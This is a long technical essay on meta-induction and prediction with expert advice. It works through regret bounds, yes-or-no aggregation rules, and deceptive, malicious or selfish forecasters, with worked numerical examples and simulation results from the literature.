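Schurz's original theorem covers a fixed, finite pool, and critics have questioned whether that is enough to justify induction. Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume’s Problem?*, argues that the approach provably fails against infinitely many alternative predictors. Sterkenburg (2022), in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction*, objects that people keep devising new prediction methods, so the guarantee has to hold for an expanding pool. Schurz answers that humans can only ever consider finitely many methods, and *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extends his theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The extended theorem also covers infinite pools if the number of groups of methods with identical predictions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Identification and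 Indetermination in the Meta Inductive Approach to Induction* still counts the expanding pool among the serious challenges to Schurz's programme. The objection matters more for solving Hume's problem than for practical forecasting, because a pool that grew exponentially would soon have more members than there are people.

For a growing pool, Schurz replaces m in the bound with m(n), the number of forecasters after n rounds. If the pool gains one forecaster per round, the bound of 1.77√(ln m(n) / n) is about 0.15 after 1,000 rounds and 0.02 after 100,000. In general, it vanishes in the long run only if

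ln m(n) / n → 0.

Growth "slower than exponential" has to mean that ln m(n) / n → 0. The formula printed in Schurz's lecture notes, m(n)/eⁿ → 0, is too weak. A pool of size m(n) = e^(n/2) satisfies it, because m(n)/eⁿ = e^(−n/2) shrinks to zero. But ln m(n) / n stays at 1/2, so the bound stays at 1.25 per round, which guarantees nothing.

A better proof would not make the weaker condition sufficient, because the regret itself can stay high in such a pool. In a yes-or-no game of 100 rounds, for example, a pool of this size has e³⁰, or about 10¹³, members by round 60. The remaining 40 rounds have only 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², possible sequences of outcomes, so the pool can include a forecaster for every sequence, and one of them will be right in all 40 rounds. An opponent who chooses the outcomes can make the aggregator lose at least 0.5 in each of these rounds. Even if the forecaster who is always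 right joined in round 60 and is assigned the aggregator's own loss for the earlier rounds, the aggregator's regret is at least 20, or 0.2 per round over the whole game. The same construction works for longer games, with the same regret per round.

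## Yes-or-no forecasts, which cannot be averaged

The regret bound for exponential weights assumes that the aggregator may announce any number between 0 and 1. The bound covers yes-or-no outcomes, but it fails when the aggregator's answer must also be 0 or 1, as some decisions require. A town either evacuates or stays, and a juror votes to convict or acquit, even if the weighted average of the forecasts is 0.6.

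### A game that defeats every fixed rule

Schurz proves this with a pool that also defeats one-favourite methods. One forecaster always predicts 1, the other always predicts 0, and the outcome is always the opposite of the aggregator's forecast. The aggregator is wrong in all n rounds and the better forecaster is wrong in at most n/2, so the aggregator's regret is at least n/2.

When only 0 and 1 are allowed, every deterministic rule loses the game, including rules that compute weights and rules that ignore the pool, because any permitted answer copies one of the two forecasters. An opponent who knows the rule can work out its answers before the game starts and choose a sequence of outcomes that makes all of them wrong.

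When the weight is split almost evenly between yes and no, an aggregator that may average can limit its loss by answering about 0.5. An aggregator that must answer yes or no has to round, which breaks the convexity step in the proof of the regret bound. That step requires the aggregator's loss to be no greater than the forecasters' weighted average loss. If 51 per cent of the weight is on the wrong answer, the weighted average loss is 0.51, but the aggregator's loss after rounding is 1.

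Feldbacher-Escamilla suggests excluding such games by imposing rationality conditions on the forecasters. Each must state a probability as well as a yes-or-no answer. A yes requires a probability above 0.5, and in the long run that probability must equal the forecaster's rate of correct answers. If both forecasters are right half the time, the one who always says yes would need a probability that is above 0.5 but also equal to 0.5, so the conditions exclude that forecaster. These conditions may suit a theory of rational belief, but they don't protect an aggregator, because a deceiver has no reason to obey them.

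### The weighted majority vote

In Littlestone and Warmuth's original algorithm, the aggregator compares the total weight of the forecasters who say yes with that of those who say no, and gives the answer with the larger total. It then multiplies the weight of everyone who was wrong by β = exp(−η). If the vote makes M mistakes and the best of m forecasters makes M*, the bound that Ortner quotes is

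M ≤ (M* ln(1/β) + ln m) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

The proof again tracks the total weight, which starts at m. When the vote is wrong, at least half the weight was on the wrong answer and is multiplied by β, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous value. After M mistakes, the total is at most m((1 + β)/2)^M. It is also at least the weight of the best forecaster, β^M*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

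The table shows what the bound allows with ten forecasters.

| β | Multiple of the best forecaster's mistakes | Added term | Limit if the best makes 20 mistakes | Limit if the best makes 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 4.9 | 64 | 595 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 8.0 | 56 | 490 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 44.9 | 86 | 456 |
| 0.99 | 2.005 | 459.4 | 499 | 860 |

The number of rounds doesn't appear in the bound. As β approaches 1, the multiple approaches 2 without reaching it, and the added term grows without limit. No deterministic method can guarantee a multiple below 2 in long games, because any such method makes n mistakes in the game above, while the better forecaster makes at most n/2.

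A deterministic vote cannot match the average's regret bound of order √(n ln m), whatever β is. Ortner says that a suitable β turns the bound above into one of that order, and Schurz has since written that the vote's worst-case regret bounds are as good as the average's, but neither claim is right for a deterministic vote. The multiple is always above 2, so the bound on regret always includes a term larger than M*, which can grow in proportion to n. No better proof can fix this, because in the game with two constant forecasters the vote's regret grows at least a hundredfold between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds for any β, while √(n ln m) grows tenfold.

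The mistake probably comes from confusing two algorithms. Hedge uses the same weights and has a regret bound of that order, but its loss in each round is the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, not the loss of a yes-or-no answer. Schurz cites a section of a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David for his claim, and Feldbacher-Escamilla cites the same section for the randomised method.

The vote fails against deceivers when those who err together hold more than half the weight. With the two extreme deceivers from the earlier examples, the vote follows whichever has the larger weight and is wrong in all 1,000 rounds, just like imitate-the-best. With ten deceivers, if only the one with the largest weight errs in each round, the other nine outvote it and the vote makes no mistakes, while the weighted average loses about 106. If the ten instead coordinate so that the six with the largest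 weights err in each round, the vote is again always wrong. Each deceiver then makes 600 mistakes, and the weighted average loses at most 634.

### Drawing the answer at random

An aggregator can also answer yes with a probability equal to the share of the weight held by forecasters who say yes. If that share is 0.7 and the outcome is 1, the aggregator is wrong with probability 0.3, which is also the absolute loss from announcing 0.7. Its expected loss equals the loss of the weighted average in every round, so the same bound applies, and its expected cumulative loss is at most √(n ln m / 2) above that of the best forecaster.

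Drawing an answer this way is the same as picking one forecaster at random, with probability equal to its share of the weight, and copying its answer. This also works for losses that aren't convex because, as Schurz notes, the expected loss is always linear in the probabilities. Under the earlier hit-or-miss rule, forecasts of 0.95 and 0.3 lost 0 and 1, and their average lost 1. Choosing between the two forecasts with a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.5.

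The actual loss can be higher than the expected loss, but in a long game it is unlikely to be much higher per round. A version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows for opponents who react to earlier rounds gives a 95 per cent chance that, after 1,000 rounds, the excess is at most 39 units, or 0.039 per round.

The guarantee requires the opponent to fix the outcome before it receives the aggregator's answer. Feldbacher-Escamilla allows the opponent to know the algorithm and the current probabilities. It may also know all the past draws, since each new draw is independent of them, but it must not know the current one. If it did, it could contradict every answer, and the aggregator would always lose, as in the earlier game.

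An opponent who knows only the probabilities can still choose the outcome the aggregator is less likely to predict. Against the two constant forecasters, this strategy produces the same losses as the earlier game with two deceivers, so at the same learning rate the expected regret after 1,000 rounds is again only 9.3.

Schurz requires the aggregator's choice to be independent of the outcome, which, taken literally, would exclude this opponent. Suppose the opponent sets the outcome to 0 whenever the aggregator's probability of answering yes is 0.7, and to 1 whenever it is 0.3. Over the whole game, the aggregator says yes more often when the outcome is 0, so answers and outcomes are not independent. Among rounds with the same probability, however, they are independent. Feldbacher-Escamilla states this weaker condition, which is all the guarantee requires.

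In his lecture notes, Schurz counts it as a strong disadvantage that randomising "excludes deceptive scenarious". This is too sweeping, because randomising excludes only deceivers who can respond to the current draw and still covers those who err whenever their weight is high. The objection still matters for his justification of induction, which has to cover worlds where the opponent foresees the draw.

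Outcomes can also react to the current draw without any deception. If a traffic service draws the answer "yes, the bridge will be jammed" and publishes it, drivers may avoid the bridge and make the answer wrong. The service could keep its answer private until the outcome is settled, but then nobody could use it.

The draw also has to be unpredictable. Feldbacher-Escamilla describes a substitute for random draws that alternates between yes and no so that the frequencies match the probabilities, but he points out that the opponent must not know the scheme. With real randomness, the opponent may know everything about the scheme except its next result. Ortner thinks that access to independent random variables may be too strong an assumption and that drawing hypotheses at random is an unnatural way to do science.

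### Splitting the answers among several aggregators

Schurz's own remedy, published in 2008, needs no randomness. It uses k aggregators instead of one. They all compute the same weighted average p, then split their answers so that the share who say yes is as close as possible to p. In Feldbacher-Escamilla's version, the aggregators are numbered from 1 to k, and aggregator i says yes if i is at most kp rounded to the nearest whole number.

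His example has k = 10 and p = 0.75. Ten times 0.75 is 7.5, which his rule rounds up to 8 (his text has seven), so eight say yes and two say no. If the outcome is 0, their average loss is 0.8, compared with 0.75 for an aggregator that could announce p. If the outcome is 1, it is 0.2 instead of 0.25. Rounding never changes the share by more than half of 1/k, so it adds at most

1/(2k)

to the average loss per round, or 0.05 for ten aggregators. Thorn and Schurz give exactly this extra term. For questions with q possible answers, Schurz's lecture notes have (q − 1)/(2k), which is 0.1 for ten aggregators predicting sunny, rainy or windy weather.

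The term doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows, although Thorn and Schurz describe it as a short-run loss. Over 1,000 rounds it can add 50 units of loss with ten aggregators and 5 with a hundred. With a fixed number of aggregators, k, the guarantee therefore limits the group's long-run average regret to 1/(2k) per round rather than to zero. In return, the guarantee holds even if the opponent sees all k answers before choosing the outcome.

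The limit applies only to the group's average. Each member follows a deterministic rule, so an opponent can work out one member's predictions in advance and make them all wrong. Suppose ten aggregators face the two constant forecasters for 1,000 rounds at η = 0.0745, and the outcome always contradicts number 5, which predicts yes whenever p is at least 0.45. These outcomes keep p between 0.44 and 0.5, so numbers 1 to 4 always predict yes and numbers 6 to 10 always predict no. Number 5 makes 1,000 mistakes, the first four make 501 each and the last five make 499 each. The average is 550, which is 51 more than the better forecaster's 499 and within the limit of 69.

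Thorn and Schurz therefore assume that the members share their success. If ten investors pool their returns equally, number 5 receives the same as everyone else, so the group's guarantee also holds for each member. Many consequences can't be shared this way. For example, a household that stays at home during a flood gains nothing from the correct decisions of nine others.

The group also cannot combine its ten answers into one. Feldbacher-Escamilla observes that any method that produces a single yes or no from the members' answers is itself a deterministic rule, so some sequence of outcomes defeats it. Choosing one member at random would work, but that reintroduces the random draw and its condition on what the opponent knows.

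The next table gives the limits when the best of ten forecasters makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. All three methods use η = 0.136.

| Method | Limit on loss | What the opponent may know before choosing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority vote | 242 | Everything, including the answer |
| Random draw | 134, in expectation | Everything except the current draw |
| Ten aggregators | 184, on average per member | Everything, including all ten answers |

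For a single decision that affects everyone, such as an evacuation, only the vote and the draw are available. The draw has the stronger guarantee against mistakes, but when 90 per cent of the weight is on a flood, it still produces advice to stay one time in ten. If the side with most of the weight is nearly always right, the vote makes fewer mistakes.

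## Deceivers who build trust first or adapt to their weights

The regret bound limits the aggregator's total loss over a whole game, but it doesn't limit how much of that loss falls in the most important rounds. A deceiver can therefore earn nearly all the weight with good forecasts, then forecast badly in the rounds where a mistake does the most harm. Regret can also be a misleading measure when forecasters respond to their weights, because it compares the aggregator with the forecasts they actually made, and they might have forecast differently if the aggregator had relied on them more or less.

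### A late betrayal

Suppose an honest forecaster loses 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds of a yes-or-no game. A deceiver loses nothing in the first 900 rounds and 1 in each of the last 100. The aggregator takes a weighted average of their forecasts, using absolute loss and η = 0.0745.

| Rounds | Honest forecaster | Deceiver | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–900 | 90 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 901–1,000 | 10 | 100 | 90.9 |
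| Total loss | 100 | 100 | 100.2 |

The aggregator's regret is 0.2, far below the bound of 18.6. But its loss over the last 100 rounds is about 91, compared with 10 for the honest forecaster.

Before round 901, the deceiver leads by 90 units and has 99.9 per cent of the weight. Each wrong forecast then cuts its lead by 0.9 units, so after 50 in a row it still has 97 per cent of the weight. The weights become equal only when the game ends.

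Regret stays low because the deceiver's help before the betrayal offset the harm it did afterwards. The aggregator lost 81 units less than the honest forecaster in the first 900 rounds and 81 units more in the last 100. The regret bound guarantees that, whenever a betrayal begins, the aggregator's extra loss from then on, relative to the honest forecaster, exceeds its earlier advantage by at most 18.6 units.

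That is enough protection for a shop that forecasts daily sales, if a bad forecast costs the same on any day, but not for a firm that would go bankrupt after 50 bad forecasts in a row.

### Betrayal when the stakes are high

If a mistake in the last 100 rounds does ten times as much harm as an earlier one, the total harm from the aggregator's mistakes is 919, compared with 190 for the honest forecaster's. The regret bound does not account for this difference because the aggregator scored every round as equally important.

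The aggregator can instead multiply each loss by the stakes of its round. Losses must stay between 0 and 1, so it divides them all by the highest possible stakes, which it has to know in advance. In the example, the maximum loss is then 0.1 in an ordinary round and 1 in a high-stakes round. The deceiver enters round 901 with a lead of only 9 units and loses it after ten wrong forecasts. The aggregator's total stakes-weighted loss, before the division, falls from 919 to 286.

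The regret bound now covers losses weighted by their stakes, but it is measured in high-stakes rounds. A bound of 18.6 such rounds is useful if there are 100 of them, but not if there is only one. Suppose the two forecasters behave as before for 999 rounds, and the deceiver errs in a final round that matters 1,000 times as much as any other. With losses scaled to the stakes, the ordinary rounds barely affect the weights, so the deceiver has 50.2 per cent of the weight in the final round. The aggregator loses 0.55 in that round, compared with 0.1 for the honest forecaster. Without scaling, the aggregator would have lost almost 1.

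Scaling helps here only because it makes the aggregator almost ignore the forecaster's track record. If a forecaster treats low-stakes and decisive rounds differently, no weighting rule can use the low-stakes rounds to predict how the forecaster will behave in a decisive one. The aggregator would need other evidence, such as what the forecaster stands to gain.

### Returning some weight to everyone

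The deceiver keeps its weight for so long because exponential weights never forget. The main remedy is the fixed-share rule, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the 1990s. After the usual exponential update, the aggregator collects a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among all m forecasters. If vᵢ is forecaster i's share after the exponential update, its share in the next round is

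(1 − α)vᵢ + α/m.

No share can then fall below α/m, so a forecaster who starts to do better never has to make up an unlimited deficit.

The rule's benchmark is the best sequence of forecasters, not the best single one. Take any sequence that switches forecaster k times in n rounds. The aggregator's loss exceeds that of the sequence by at most

[(k + 1) ln m + k ln(1/α) + (n − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))] / η + ηn/8.

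The proof again treats every sequence as a separate forecaster. A sequence with k switches starts with a weight of at least (1/m)(α/m)ᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, and the expression in square brackets is minus the logarithm of this lower bound. The update above produces the same forecasts as weighting all the sequences would.

In the late-betrayal example, the best sequence with one switch follows the deceiver for 900 rounds and the honest forecaster for 100, and loses 10. Setting α = k/(n − 1), or about 0.001, and η = 0.273 gives the smallest bound, 68. The aggregator doesn't need to know when the switch comes or which forecaster is the deceiver.

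The aggregator's actual loss is about 4 in the first 900 rounds and 25 in the last 100, for a total of 29 instead of 100. When the betrayal starts, the honest forecaster still has 1.8 per cent of the weight, and 16 rounds later it has more than half. With the higher learning rate (η = 0.273) but no sharing, the aggregator would have lost 98 in the last 100 rounds.

The faster response raises the limit on regret from 18.6 to 68, and it raises regret against the two extreme deceivers of the earlier sections from 9.3 to about 34. An aggregator designed to compete with sequences of ten switches has a limit of 178, or 0.18 per round.

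The rule also lets deceivers recover. With these settings, a deceiver who has fallen 100 units behind has to make up at most 28 of them, instead of all 100, to regain half the weight. The rule therefore helps deceivers who alternate between honest and dishonest spells, even though it limits the damage from each dishonest spell.

### What regret leaves out when forecasters react

If a forecaster's accuracy depends on its weight, its recorded loss differs from the loss the aggregator would have had by following it.

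Two analysts, for example, might work hard only when they are the main adviser. Each loses 0.1 in rounds when it has at least 90 per cent of the weight and 0.4 in all other rounds. The aggregator starts them with equal weights, so both lose 0.4, and their identical records keep the weights equal. After 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which they err in the same direction, the aggregator and both analysts have each lost 400, so regret is zero. If the aggregator had followed only one of the analysts from the start, it would have lost 100.

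In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) propose policy regret, a measure that accounts for such reactions. It is the aggregator's loss minus the lowest loss it would have had by following one forecaster throughout, given how everyone would have reacted to that choice. In the example, policy regret is 300. If nobody reacts to the aggregator, policy regret equals ordinary regret.

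Ordinary regret can also be too pessimistic, as it was for the avoidance method. The table again uses the pool of two extreme deceivers and an honest forecaster who always loses 0.3. The aggregator would have lost 1,000 if it had followed either deceiver throughout, so the benchmark for policy regret is the honest forecaster's loss of 300.

| Method | Loss in 1,000 rounds | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
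|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | 720 | 420 | 420 |
| Avoidance method | 301.4 | 300.4 | 1.4 |
| Exponential weights | 305 | 5 | 5 |

By policy regret, the avoidance method is the best of the three.

If at least one forecaster's losses don't depend on the weights, the ordinary regret bound still limits how much more the aggregator can lose than it would have lost by following that forecaster. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) denies that ordinary regret has any natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary, which is too strong for a mixed pool. Exponential weights do well in the table because the pool contains an honest forecaster, and badly with the two analysts because both react to their weights.

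No method can guarantee low policy regret in every game. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who always remembers the aggregator's first choice. The aggregator loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does, if it started with one particular option, and loses nothing if it started with any other. An aggregator that doesn't know which option is the bad one can't avoid the risk of starting with it.

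A guarantee is possible if the forecasters' reactions depend only on a limited number of the aggregator's recent choices. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks. The aggregator draws one forecaster at random, copies it for the whole block, and records only its average loss in that block. It then updates the probabilities for the next draw. The forecasters have time to adjust to the choice, so most of the block shows how the chosen forecaster performs while it is in use. A deceiver gains nothing by predicting perfectly while unused, because the aggregator doesn't score those forecasts.

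The method learns slowly because it uses only the chosen forecaster's results in each round. With a standard algorithm for this setting, its policy regret over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with √n for ordinary regret. For two forecasters whose reactions depend on the last ten choices, the bound on policy regret is about 0.09 per round after a million rounds, using blocks of about 350 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

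In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an agent also judges advice only by acting on it. Every adviser promises a reward, and the agent must keep testing any adviser who repeatedly promises more than the agent expects to get. It may reject such an adviser only if the promises fail when it follows them. In one example, a safe option gives a reward of 0.5, and another would give 1 if the agent didn't choose it but gives 0 if it does. An agent that always takes the safe option has an ordinary regret of 0.5 in every round. Under this theory, the agent learns to take the safe option because the other gives nothing when chosen. The result holds only in the long run and doesn't limit losses over a fixed number of rounds.

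### A malicious forecaster who knows the outcomes

In several papers, one forecaster aims to maximise the aggregator's loss. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) pairs an honest forecaster, who is right with probability μ in each round, with a malicious one who knows every outcome in advance. Both answer yes or no. The aggregator predicts the weighted average of their answers, updates the weights with a fixed learning rate, and is scored by absolute loss.

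If the malicious forecaster must commit to a complete plan before the game, lying in every round is close to its best option in long games. The late-betrayal example fits this result, since a forecaster who incurs a loss of 1 in each of the 1,000 rounds raises the aggregator's total loss to 109.5, whereas the patient deceiver raises it only to 100.2. Building trust helps a deceiver who wants to do harm at a particular time, but not one who wants to maximise the aggregator's total loss.

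A malicious forecaster who can adapt to the honest one's mistakes does better. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, describe a strategy that alternates between two levels of weight:

1. At the higher share, ρ, the malicious forecaster lies. If the honest one is right, the aggregator loses ρ and the malicious forecaster's share falls to a lower level, g.
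2. At the lower share, g, it tells the truth. If the honest one is wrong, the malicious forecaster's share rises back to ρ, and the aggregator loses 1 − g.

If both are right or both are wrong, the shares don't change. Over a full cycle, the lie costs the aggregator ρ and the truth saves it only g, so the malicious forecaster gains the difference. In the long run, the aggregator's average loss is

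1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g),

where 1 − μ is the honest forecaster's own average loss. With μ = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and η = 1, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.237. At η = 0.0745 the extra loss is only 0.003 per round, or 3 units in 1,000 rounds, because one error moves so little weight.

Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 in this example. For most learning rates, the ordinary regret bound gives a tighter upper limit. With a fixed η, the aggregator's average loss in a long game exceeds the honest forecaster's by at most η/8, so it is at most 0.325 at η = 1 and 0.209 at η = 0.0745.

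They conclude that the algorithm "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts". This is true if the learning rate stays fixed while the game grows without limit, but it doesn't contradict the regret bound, which uses a lower rate for a longer game.

The results also assume a very well-informed opponent. Etesami and colleagues show that a malicious forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes does best by answering at random. Their simulations use η = 1, far above the rates that protect against deceivers. In these simulations, an adaptive opponent does more damage than one following a fixed plan, and the gap widens as the game gets longer.

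### Falling learning rates and falsified scores

Bayraktar and colleagues lower the learning rate over time to protect the aggregator in long games, setting η = √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t. They state that the average loss then approaches 1 − μ, which would mean the malicious forecaster has no lasting effect on it. But their printed formula multiplies each loss by the rate for its own round, whereas the textbook theorem they cite applies the current rate to all past losses.

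The difference matters because the printed formula makes early rounds count more than late ones. A loss in round 10 has ten times the effect of the same loss in round 1,000, which helps a deceiver who behaves well at first. In the late-betrayal example, the deceiver would still have 99.9 per cent of the weight after 100 wrong forecasts in a row, compared with 50 per cent under the textbook rule.

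*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) compares the two rules when someone falsifies the scores. In its model, each forecaster's true losses follow a fixed probability distribution, and the best forecaster's average loss is lower than anyone else's by at least Δ. An opponent alters the aggregator's recorded losses, as fake users might when they submit false ratings to a recommendation service. The total corruption, C, is the sum of the largest change to any forecaster's loss in each round. For example, changing one forecaster's recorded loss from 0 to 1 in each of 20 rounds gives C = 20.

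When the aggregator applies the current rate to the whole record, its expected regret in true losses is at most a constant times

(ln m)/Δ + C,

however long the game lasts. The aggregator doesn't need to know Δ or C. Some dependence on C is unavoidable, because an opponent who hides all differences between the forecasters for the first C rounds leaves the aggregator guessing. With the other rule, corruption in the early rounds can cost at least a constant times C/Δ. If Δ is 0.05, each falsified round could then do about twenty times as much harm. In simulations with two forecasters, this second rule did slightly better on clean records and much worse on corrupted ones.

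Amir and colleagues prove a bound that improves on the ordinary one only in long games. If the aggregator knows Δ and sets η = Δ/2, true regret is at most 4(ln m)/Δ + 4C. With ten forecasters, Δ = 0.1 and C = 20, this limit is 172 units. The ordinary regret bound plus 2C also limits true regret, to 74 units over 1,000 rounds and 1,113 over a million.

These results don't cover a deceiver who builds trust and later betrays it. That deceiver's bad forecasts harm the aggregator, whereas in this model the true losses are unaffected and only the record of them is false.

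### Forecasters who misreport to gain weight

A forecaster may also misreport to gain influence, without meaning to harm the aggregator. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of pollsters whose public ratings affect their future income. In the paper's model, each forecaster has a private belief and reports the number that maximises its expected weight.

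Under absolute loss, the best announcement is always 0 or 1. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a 49 per cent chance and another is certain it will happen. The first announces 0 and the second announces 1. Their beliefs average 0.745, but their announcements average 0.5.

The regret bound still holds for the announced forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that the aggregator does nearly as well as the best forecaster's real beliefs would. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that under absolute loss, and under mild technical conditions, no algorithm can make regret against those beliefs vanish. In long games, their best truthful method has an expected loss at most 2.62 times that of the best forecaster.

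Squared loss removes most of the problem. If the aggregator multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, a forecaster maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss, which under squared loss means reporting its true belief. Exponential weights have this property only approximately, because exp(−η × loss) is not linear in the loss. At η = 0.0745, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance maximises its expected weight by announcing 70.6 per cent. At η = 0.5, the rate that gave the low regret bound for squared loss, it does best by announcing 75 per cent.

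Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that forecasters care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. This gives forecasters an incentive to misreport even when the update is linear. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance and at least two others all give it 0. If the event happens, the others lose much of their weight, so a good forecast earns a larger share in that case. The first forecaster therefore gains by announcing more than 50 per cent. The incentive is weak at low learning rates. With exponential weights, three forecasters and η = 0.0745, the best announcement is about 50.6 per cent.

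Their solution is to update the shares directly. If sᵢ is a forecaster's share, ℓᵢ its loss and a the weighted average loss of the pool, the new share is

sᵢ(1 − η(ℓᵢ − a)).

The new shares always add up to 1, so the aggregator never has to divide them by a total that depends on the forecasts. Each share depends linearly on the forecaster's own loss, so under squared loss honest forecasts maximise the expected share. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes such linear updates as a simple way to get honest forecasts when the aggregator can consult only some of the forecasters.

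With m forecasters and n rounds, regret under the new truthful rule is at most 2√(n ln m). For ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds that limit is 96 units, compared with 4.6 on the announced forecasts for exponential weights under squared loss. In tests on data from a forecasting contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, Freeman and colleagues found that the truthful rule had almost the same regret as the standard update that multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss. Its regret is still higher than exponential weights can achieve under squared loss, and the gain in honesty is small at low learning rates.

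The truthfulness proof assumes that forecasters care only about their share in the next round, so it doesn't cover a deceiver who sacrifices influence now to gain more later. Freeman and colleagues propose another algorithm that keeps forecasters honest when they plan ahead, but they show only by simulation that its regret per round shrinks. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) also studies forecasters who plan ahead.

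### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that even squared loss can reward dishonesty when forecasts influence events. In one of its examples, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consider the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, announcing a probability p makes the actual probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate announcement is 0.6, with an expected squared loss of 0.24. Announcing 1 raises the actual probability to 0.8 and lowers the expected loss to 0.20, so a forecaster who wants the best score exaggerates the danger and makes the run more likely. For yes-or-no events, the principal can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring announcement as close as desired to an accurate one,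 if the forecaster's influence is limited. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this. No-regret learning does lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts, because it compares each forecast with the alternatives on the outcome that occurred, so a forecaster gets no credit for influencing that outcome.

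## Results from simulations and real forecasting records

The regret bound limits the damage deceivers can do over a long game, but many real records are short. With three forecasters, 20 yes-or-no questions and a learning rate that falls over time, the bound is 5 units. If the best forecaster in the pool always says 0.5, and so loses 10 units, the aggregator could lose up to 15. Simulations and real records show how close the method's actual regret comes to the bound.

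### Every possible game of 20 rounds

Schurz and Thorn compared exponential weights with imitate-the-best and with simple weighting, which weights forecasters by their lead over the aggregator. They tested each method on every possible sequence of 20 yes-or-no outcomes, about a million in all. The pool had three simple forecasters. One predicted whichever outcome had been more common so far, another predicted the opposite, and the third always predicted 0.5.

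Under absolute loss, exponential weights were the best of the three at avoiding heavy losses. Simple weighting did better in the rare sequences where one outcome dominated.

For example, when all 20 outcomes are 1, the best forecaster forecasts 0.5 in round 1 and is right from then on, so it loses 0.5 in total. No forecaster is ahead of the aggregator at the start of round 1 or round 2. If an aggregator with simple weighting forecasts 0.5 in both rounds, it then gives the best forecaster all the weight and loses 1.0 in total. Exponential weights leave the other two forecasters some influence, so the aggregator still loses 0.24 in round 3 and 0.01 in round 10, for a total of 1.6. Its regret is 1.1, compared with 0.5 for simple weighting and an upper bound of 5.

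Slow forgetting helps in sequences without a pattern because the forecaster who always predicts 0.5 keeps more of its weight. Imitate-the-best did very badly in some of these sequences.

Schurz and Thorn also ran every 20-round game in which the outcome is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The table gives the average cumulative squared loss.

| Method | Average loss over 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Always predict 0.5 | 2.13 |
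| Exponential weights | 2.22 |
| Simple weighting | 2.45 |
| Imitate-the-best | 2.50 |
| Predict the average outcome so far | 2.51 |

Exponential weights lost only 0.09 units more than always predicting 0.5, even though the pool included a forecaster designed to predict as far as possible from the average so far. Regret was smaller in random samples of a million games lasting 50 and 100 rounds.

These pools contained no deceivers, so the figures show how much accuracy is lost by using the protection when nobody is attacking. The average loss is small. But always predicting 0.5 ranks first in the table, so it is unclear whether learning from past records helps at all.

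### The no-free-lunch objection

Wolpert showed in the 1990s that no prediction method beats any other when averaged over all possible sequences, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any rule that predicts from past breakfasts makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so every rule is wrong half the time on average.

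In the 20-round simulation, all the methods also lost exactly 10 units on average under absolute loss, including the one that always bets against the more common outcome. After any past record, the two outcomes are equally likely, so a prediction of p loses 1 − p in one case and p in the other, an average of 0.5 per round whatever p is. The only advantage of exponential weights was that they rarely lost much more than 10 units.

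Under squared loss, the two continuations give losses of (1 − p)² and p². Their average is lowest at p = 0.5, so the cautious forecaster comes first in the table.

The theorem depends on counting every sequence equally, which is the same as assuming that a fair coin decides each outcome, so the past contains no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the equal weighting unmotivated and note that it can be seen as assuming that learning is impossible. The assumption also becomes more extreme in longer games. One of the two outcomes occurs at least three quarters of the time in 4 per cent of 20-round sequences, but in fewer than one in a million 100-round sequences.

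Schurz and Thorn also tried counting every overall frequency of ones equally, instead of every sequence. Under absolute loss, predicting the more common outcome then did best, followed closely by the three methods that learn from the forecasters' records. When they assumed a weaker preference for regular sequences and used squared loss, exponential weights had the best average.

Wolpert objects that this favours a convenient assumption about the world. In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz replies that his argument isn't tied to any such assumption. He is right about the regret bound, which holds for each sequence separately, but the simulation averages do depend on how the sequences are counted.

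The objection also matters less for a pool of informed forecasters, because the theorem covers only methods whose predictions carry no information about the next outcome beyond what past outcomes provide. A meteorologist who has seen this morning's satellite image has additional information, and so does a deceiver who knows the answer and lies about it.

### Football tipsters and city sizes

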